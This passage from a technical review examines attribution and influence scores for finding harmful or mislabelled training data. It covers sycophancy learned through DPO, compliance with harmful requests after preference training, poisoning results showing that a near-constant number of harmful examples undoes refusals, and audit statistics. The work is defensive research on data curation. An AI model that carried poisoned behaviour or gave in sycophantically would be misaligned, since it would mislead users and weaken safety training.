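A random pair with a flipped label outscored a random unflipped pair 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Simpler detectors, based on the model's confidence or on distances between activations, reached about 60% at best. Because flipped labels were rare, the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.24 for length and 0.12 for sycophancy, about three times chance. The scores are therefore useful for choosing pairs to review but too unreliable for deleting pairs automatically.

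Review worked well on the original human labels. Annotators who could not see those labels disagreed with them on 47 of the 100 pairs that the length test ranked as most harmful, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. For the sycophancy test, the counts were 55 and 33.

Automatic pruning has weaker support. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, scored about 8,500 pairs of short summaries against 100 validation pairs and tested the retrained reward models on 1,000 other pairs. Removing the worst 10% raised accuracy by at most 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. Gradient similarity seemed no better than random removal at finding harmful pairs. However, both methods largely ranked the same pairs as worst, so the difference between them may be noise.

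### Correcting the data behind unsafe outputs

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different team, made an early attempt to turn scores into a correction in *Correcting Large Language Model Behavior via Influence Function*. Their method, LANCET, starts from a model's undesirable outputs and uses a keyword search to find related training examples. It scores these with a variant of EK-FAC that treats several layers as one unit. It then pairs examples that promote the behaviour with examples that inhibit it, and trains the model to make the promoting examples less likely and the inhibiting ones more likely. Another term in the training objective, applied to examples with little influence, keeps the model's other behaviour close to what it was.

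The team reported fewer unsafe replies, including on unfamiliar kinds of harmful prompt. Later work supports the decision to train against the examples more than the scores. Rosser and Lee found that deleting the examples chosen by EK-FAC did no better than random deletion for most behaviours, while Luo and colleagues got much larger effects from rewriting. Because LANCET uses a keyword search, it never scores harmful examples that share few words with the unsafe outputs.

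Goodfire studied a safety failure that arose naturally in preference training. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B complied with harmful requests that it had refused before, when those requests came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. In many of the pairs that Goodfire's activation vector ranked highest, the chosen response was compliant and the rejected one was a refusal. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs cut harmful replies by 63%, and swapping their labels instead cut harmful replies by 78%.

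A version of LESS adapted to DPO and an LLM judge both reduced the behaviour less than the activation vector did at that size, but more than it did at the smallest number of removals. Removing data from the four worst of the 20 models that had written the responses worked best, reducing the behaviour by 84%.

Ranking pairs can fail completely when every pair contributes a little to the behavior. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that DPO made OLMo 3 7B abandon correct answers under pressure more often, with the rate rising from 12% to 32%. A search of the preference data found only 11 pairs in which a user made a factual correction, and none showed sycophantic agreement.

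The sycophancy seems to come from which models wrote the responses. In about half the data, a large Qwen model wrote every chosen response and a small one wrote every rejected response. The large model gave in to pressure 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on that half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when all its labels were reversed. Yet removing the 60,000 pairs that Goodfire's method ranked highest did not reduce sycophancy.

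Blank and colleagues did not report testing gradient-based scores, but these would probably face the same difficulty. If 100,000 pairs each push the model slightly in the same direction, their scores are nearly equal, and removing the highest-scoring pairs is little better than removing pairs at random. Choosing response writers with similar rates of sycophancy addresses the cause directly. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) propose using interpretability methods to inspect what preference data teaches before training on it.

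### Optimising for the validation set

A score measures how much a training pair helps on the validation set, so selecting by score can improve results there while making the model worse elsewhere. Suppose every validation pair is about weapons. Training pairs A, B and C raise the model's tendency to refuse weapons requests by 3, 2 and 1, and change its tendency to refuse fraud requests by 0, −2 and +2. A curator who keeps the two highest-scoring pairs chooses A and B, which makes the model worse at refusing fraud requests. Truncation would not help, because B is in the middle of the ranking. If the validation set covered both harms equally, the scores would be 1.5, 0 and 1.5, and the curator would keep A and C.

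Min and colleagues showed that the scores depend closely on the validation set. In the length test, flipped pairs outscored unflipped ones 80% of the time when the validation responses were concise, and 62% of the time with a similar validation set drawn from another dataset. When the validation set favoured long responses, the figure was 20%, so the ranking was largely reversed.

They also flipped the labels of the pairs scored as most harmful and retrained the reward models. The table shows accuracy when they flipped 1.5 times as many labels as they had originally corrupted.

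| Training labels | Concise (target) | Verbose | Less sycophantic (target) | More sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 49.9% | 44.9% | 55.6% | 74.0% |
| Corrupted, then flipped by score | 64.1% | 38.1% | 71.9% | 68.0% |
| Original human labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 62.6% | 74.0% |

In both tests, flipping labels by score raised accuracy on the target set and lowered it on the opposite set, compared with training on the original labels. This evidence is limited. The target-set accuracies are biased upward because the scores were computed from the same validation pairs. The concise and verbose sets together make up the whole validation split, on which these reward models scored 47% to 49%, no better than guessing. The six-point drop on the more sycophantic set is a difference of nine pairs.

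Random mistakes in the validation set are less dangerous than a consistent bias. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues flipped 40% of their validation labels, Llama 3.1 8B still reached 80.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 78.4% when trained on the full data. Near the start of DPO, flipping a random 40% of the labels shrinks the average target gradient to about a fifth of its length but leaves its expected direction unchanged. If the validation set covers only some harms, or its safe responses are always shorter, the target gradient points in the wrong direction however many pairs the set contains.

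Building the target differently may help with some of these problems. *PRISM* (2026) weights target examples by the model's own preference for the desired response instead of counting them equally. *Concept Influence* uses a concept direction, which averages out the peculiarities of single replies. Neither method can add a kind of harm that the curator left out of the target.

None of these studies tests gradient-based selection of preference pairs on held-out kinds of safety behaviour with several training seeds. Goodfire tested on new prompts, but they elicited the same behaviour as the prompts used to build its activation vector. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias kept their test pairs separate, but those pairs compared summaries. A direct test would score the pairs against some categories of harm and retrain with several seeds. It would then measure compliance and needless refusals in the categories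 left out, and compare the results with those from a random selection of the same size.

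## How reliable the scores must be for safety decisions

How accurate an attribution ranking has to be depends on what happens when it is wrong. A mistake may waste a minute of someone's time, spoil a training run, or lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

### Three uses of a ranking

People can read the highest-ranked examples and decide which to delete. A false alarm then takes a little reading time, and a missed example leaves the data no worse than before. This use needs good precision near the top of the ranking, but errors further down hardly matter. The scores that Min and colleagues computed for preference labels were good enough for this use.

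A curator can also filter or reweight the data automatically, retrain the model and test it. The ranking then has to give better results than removing the same number of examples at random, by more than the variation between training runs. The curator doesn't need to know the filter's recall, because the test measures the behaviour directly. But the test can only catch mistakes that affect the behaviours it covers.

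Attribution scores must be most reliable when they are used as evidence that a dataset is safe, for instance because no remaining example scores above some threshold. Showing that a dataset is safe requires an upper limit on the number of harmful examples the method missed, which the scores do not provide. A harmful example can score low if the target set leaves out its kind of harm or if the model has already learned the example.

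Scores can be used to choose which examples to check before filtering. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flags preference pairs whose labels seem to contradict those of similar pairs, then has an arbitrator confirm each error before deleting or correcting anything. The paper warns that deleting pairs on the scores alone could remove rare but legitimate topics, since a prompt with no close neighbours can look wrong. Even with the extra check, cleaning a set of 160,490 pairs raised reward accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

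### A case with 100 harmful examples

Suppose a fine-tuning set has 100,000 examples, 100 of them are harmful, and any 20 of those are enough to make the model unsafe. These numbers are invented, but in the 2024 test with planted data, 20 compliant replies mixed with only 230 benign examples did undo most of Llama 2's refusals. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of harmful examples can matter more than their share, so a larger dataset may not dilute their effect much.

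A filter would have to catch at least 81 of the 100 harmful examples, a recall above 80%. Its average recall must be higher still, because the number it catches will vary by chance. If it catches each example with an independent probability of 80%, it will miss 20 or more slightly over half the time. Reducing that risk to below 5% takes an average recall of about 87%.

The amount of benign data the filter throws away depends on how well the scores separate the two groups. A common measure of separation is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random harmful example outscores a random benign one. To convert an AUC into a cost, assume that the scores of each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that both curves have the same width. If their centres are d standard deviations apart, then

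AUC = Φ(d/√2), and benign share discarded at recall R = Φ(Φ⁻¹(R) − d),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to d = 1.81.

| Recall | Harmful examples left | Benign data discarded, AUC 0.80 | AUC 0.90 | AUC 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 36% | 17% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 10 | 54% | 30% | 2% |
| 95% | 5 | 68% | 43% | 5% |
| 99% | 1 | 87% | 70% | 17% |

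The middle column is realistic for a gradient-based method on an easy task. In the test by Paulo and colleagues, EK-FAC reached an AUC of 0.917 at telling bad career advice from good. At an AUC of 0.90, a curator would have to discard about 17,000 benign examples to reach 80% recall, and nearly 70,000 to reach 99%. At an AUC of 0.99, reaching 99% recall would mean discarding only about 17,000.

The equal-width bell curves are an assumption, and real scores could perform much worse at high recall. Suppose 80 of 100 harmful examples are obvious and the other 20 have the same score distribution as benign data. The AUC is again 0.90. The filter can catch the 80 obvious examples without losing any benign data, but reaching 99% recall would mean discarding 95% of it. A curator therefore can't tell from the AUC alone how much benign data would be lost at high recall. Recall also doesn't determine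 how the retrained model will behave, as the removal tests by Rosser and Lee showed.

The same ranking would still be useful to someone reading the data. Under the normal model with an AUC of 0.90, the 500 highest-scoring examples would include about 22 harmful ones, whereas 500 random examples would usually include at most one. At a minute per example, the reader would find a harmful example about every 23 minutes instead of every 17 hours. However, about 78 harmful examples would remain further down the ranking, so the reader could not conclude that the rest of the data was clean.

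### Auditing what the filter kept

A curator can check for missed harmful examples by having people read a random sample of the retained data. If a fraction p of that data is harmful, the chance that n random examples are all harmless is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn reaches 3. So if the readers find nothing harmful in n examples, the curator can be 95% confident that less than about 3/n of the retained data is harmful.

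Readers would need to audit about 15,000 examples and find none harmful to rule out rates above 0.02%, or 20 harmful examples in 100,000. At a minute each, that takes 250 hours. A clean sample of 300 would only rule out rates above 1%, or 1,000 in 100,000. If the readers find one harmful example in a sample of n, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, and they would need nearly 24,000 audits to rule out rates above 0.02%.

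Drug safety staff use this rule when a side effect never appears in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that not observing a side effect does not mean the drug is free of it. The rule also applies to tests of the finished model. If none of 30 test prompts produces an unsafe reply, the true rate of unsafe replies to such prompts could still be around 10%.

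The calculation assumes that readers recognise every harmful example they see. If they catch only 80%, the curator needs 18,750 audits instead of 15,000. Agreement between raters can be poor even on examples that a method has already flagged. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), two raters who reviewed the same flagged training pairs had a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reading examples cannot bound the number of ordinary-looking ones that weaken a model's refusals, because readers would pass them as harmless.

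Attribution scores could shorten the audit. In the normal model with an AUC of 0.90 and 80% recall, 15 of the 20 missed examples are among the roughly 27,000 just below the cut-off. A random sample of about 5,300 from that band would probably include at least one. But sampling only from that band relies on the same ranking the audit is supposed to check. If the missed examples score like ordinary benign data, they are spread across the whole retained set, and the only safe choice is to sample at random from all of it.

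### How many times to retrain

To show that a filter works better than random removal, a curator has to compare several retrained models from each group. The usual sample-size formula for comparing two means, given in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/Δ².

Here n is the number of retrainings per arm (one way of choosing the data), σ is the standard deviation between training runs that differ only in seed, and Δ is the effect to be detected. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. When Δ equals σ, the formula gives about 16 retrainings per arm, or 17 after a correction for small samples. An effect half as large needs about 63 per arm.

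Training the 8-billion-parameter model in *Tulu 3* for two arms of 16 runs each would take 6,144 GPU-hours. SafeTulu's curators used a smaller model to compute their scores for a dataset of that size in about eight GPU-hours. Testing a ranking can therefore take hundreds of times as much compute as producing it, which helps explain why so many studies retrain only once or a few times.

A single retraining run can be misleading. Yu and colleagues trained eight control models on identical data with different seeds, and these scored between 80% and 92% on the 50 facts under study. That range suggests a standard deviation of about four points. With only one run per arm, the 7-point drop they measured after removing the plain dot product's selection could easily have been noise. The noise-to-signal ratios Vary and colleagues measured differed by a factor of 18 across tasks, so a curator has to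 estimate the noise for the behaviour in question.

Large effects need fewer runs to detect. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* used five seeds per arm, and on one test every model trained on the repaired data beat every model trained on the original data. If the repair had no effect, the chance of such a separation in either direction would be 2 in 252, or 0.8%. With three seeds per arm, it would be 2 in 20, or 10%. However, all ten runs started from a shared checkpoint at step 1,000 of 1,254, so they left out the variation that builds up over the first four-fifths of training. A curator who retrains from the start would face that variation.

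### The evidence for classifier-based filtering

Some of the evidence that is missing for attribution exists for filters that classify text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from pretraining data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their first filter flagged any document with at least two blocklisted terms. In some versions, a small classifier then reviewed the flagged documents and returned those it judged harmless to the training set.

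On labelled test documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98.2% and a precision of 44.0%, which implies that it flagged about 69% of the irrelevant documents. That is almost the same share as high recall requires in the middle column of the table. The test set was deliberately difficult, since it included general biology papers and documents that the blocklist had already flagged. In the pretraining data itself, the blocklist flagged only 8.4% of documents, because most web text is unrelated to biology.

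Recall could be lower than measured on forum posts or lecture notes, because most of the relevant test documents were scientific papers from the collection that supplied the blocklist's terms, or rewritten versions of such papers. O'Brien and colleagues also tested the retrained models on biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The model trained on unfiltered data averaged 39.7%, while four models trained with different filter combinations averaged 29.9% to 31.0%. Guessing would give 25%. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

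The experiments had no random-removal baseline and only one model for each combination. Still, all the models trained on the same number of tokens, and the four filters gave nearly the same result, so the random seed is unlikely to explain it. The knowledge was also hard to restore. After further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, the filtered models still did worse on the questions than the unfiltered one. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

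Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that a classifier's good scores can be misleading unless a model is retrained to check them. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they compared several classifiers for text about weapons of mass destruction. The best one had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96 on test documents written by a language model. Adding it as a second step to a smaller classifier made the filter worse, and a model retrained on the filtered data knew slightly more of the harmful material than one trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. Filtering with the smaller classifier alone lowered the model's accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of its advantage over guessing.

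The EleutherAI team behind the blocklist concluded in a blog post about their work, *Deep Ignorance*, that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. Erring toward removing more is reasonable in pretraining, where the lost documents are a small part of an enormous collection, but it could be a mistake in safety fine-tuning, where false alarms may remove the refusals that the model needs. Removing less text with each false alarm is one way to reduce the damage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering single tokens instead of whole documents reduced an unwanted capability just as much, while harming useful ones less.

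O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that their filtering would work for every kind of harm. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, so removing that part can keep a model from learning it. A propensity, such as a tendency to write toxic text or comply with harmful requests, does not require precise knowledge. Other researchers had found that models trained on data filtered for toxicity were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. Most behaviours curators try to change in fine-tuning are propensities, so *Deep Ignorance* sets a standard for evidence but provides little evidence on whether a similar filter would work for refusals.

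### Comparing methods at the same total cost

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (November 2026), Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues argue that developers should judge attribution by the decisions it improves, and compare it with simpler selectors given the same total resources, including those used to discover what to select. If attribution uses 100 GPU-hours to find a useful pattern and a classifier needs ten, the classifier should get the other 90 for extra training or tuning. Human inspection must also be capped.

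Matlin and colleagues want attribution to produce a reusable rule, such as a classifier for some kind of text, that researchers can test on data that wasn't used to find it. They argue that a good score may show that an example contributed to a behaviour in a past run, but it doesn't establish which property of the example mattered, whether that property predicts the effect of new data, or whether changing the data will help. Even if a change succeeds, the explanation behind it may be wrong.

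They apply this standard to IF-Guide, which penalised toxic tokens. The retraining results support the intervention, but the tests on larger models reused tokens selected from the same corpus. It is still unknown whether the pattern would hold in a new corpus, or whether the method would beat a simple token classifier if the comparison included the compute used for its EK-FAC calculations.

By the same standard, gradient-based methods did badly in the comparisons from Goodfire and *Concept Influence*, but a matched comparison would also have to count the resources used to build Goodfire's activation vector.

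Matlin and colleagues report no experiments, and their argument concerns pretraining. In fine-tuning, scoring often takes trivial compute compared with retraining, so matching scoring compute across methods changes little. Matching the search for settings matters more. A curator who retrains ten models to choose the damping and the share of data to remove should give the LLM judge ten attempts at a better prompt and cut-off. Attribution could still be worth more compute if it found harmful examples that no other selector could. Matlin and colleagues expect it to be most useful when a broad category of data contains examples with opposite effects, which a coarser method would treat alike.

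### Imperfect scores as one layer of protection

A filter that provides no proof of safety can still be worth using, because a developer can combine it with other measures. For emergent misalignment, Paulo and colleagues mention mixing in benign data chosen to reduce misalignment, suppressing unwanted concepts during training, and adding a penalty that keeps the model's answers close to its original ones.

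Combining two selectors can also reduce the benign data lost at high recall. Suppose an attribution method and an LLM judge each have an AUC of 0.90 under the normal model, and their errors are independent. Adding their scores would give an AUC of 0.965. The benign data lost would fall from 17% to 4% at 80% recall, and from 70% to 41% at 99% recall. But if both methods miss the same 20 examples, the combination will miss them too. Schoenegger and Roth found weak agreement between families of methods, so combining them could help, but some of that disagreement may be noise. A curator would have to plant examples and measure how many both methods miss.

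*Deep Ignorance* tested combining safeguards that have different weaknesses. Models trained on filtered data lacked the unwanted knowledge but could still use it when it appeared in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a topic, prevented this. Further training on unrelated text soon undid circuit breaking but not filtering. Using both gave the best protection overall, though no combination withstood an attack that retrained the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

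### A test protocol

The following test would show whether attribution improves a particular safety decision. It is meant for filtering, but the same steps work for reweighting or rewriting examples.

1. Fix the settings before the main test. These include the target set, the checkpoint, the loss, the damping and the number of examples to remove. Yu and colleagues chose EK-FAC's damping for their removal test on 200 facts that they kept separate from the ones they later tested. A safety curator could tune on one behaviour, or on a smaller model, and test on another.

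2. Train on four versions of the data: the full set, the set after attribution-based removal, the set after random removal of the same number of examples, and the set after an LLM judge has chosen the same number. Give the judge's prompt as much tuning as the attribution method received. If an activation probe is available, it deserves its own version, since probes have beaten gradients in several tests.

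3. Use several seeds for every version, with the same set of seeds throughout. A few runs on the full data will give a rough estimate of the seed-to-seed standard deviation. If the smallest improvement worth having is about that large, plan 16 or 17 runs per version. For the *Tulu 3* model, four versions with 16 runs each would take 12,288 GPU-hours, or 16 days on 32 GPUs. A curator who can't afford that should test a smaller model or report that only large effects would have been visible. The three seeds that Matlin and colleagues set as a minimum would miss most effects of one standard deviation.

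4. Measure behaviours that the target set left out. If the targets are harmful requests about weapons and fraud, the test should include other categories, new phrasings and jailbreaks. It should also have enough prompts for the result to mean something, since even 300 prompts without a failure leave room for a failure rate of 1%.

5. Check for needless refusals and lost abilities. A model that refuses everything would pass any test made up only of harmful requests. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* scores harmful and harmless prompts together, so refusing a harmless one counts as an error. It also measures refusal in two ways, which is wise because they can differ. Its base model gave a refusal phrase an average probability of 63% on harmful prompts, while a judge who read its replies counted 74% as refusals. The curator should set limits on any losses in advance. Matlin and colleagues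 suggest a drop of at most half a point on general benchmarks and a rise of at most 1% in perplexity.

6. Audit a random sample of the retained data if the aim is to show that the data is safe, and publish the number of examples read along with the number found harmful. Without that audit, the retraining results can support the claim that the filter helped, but not that it left fewer than 20 harmful examples behind.
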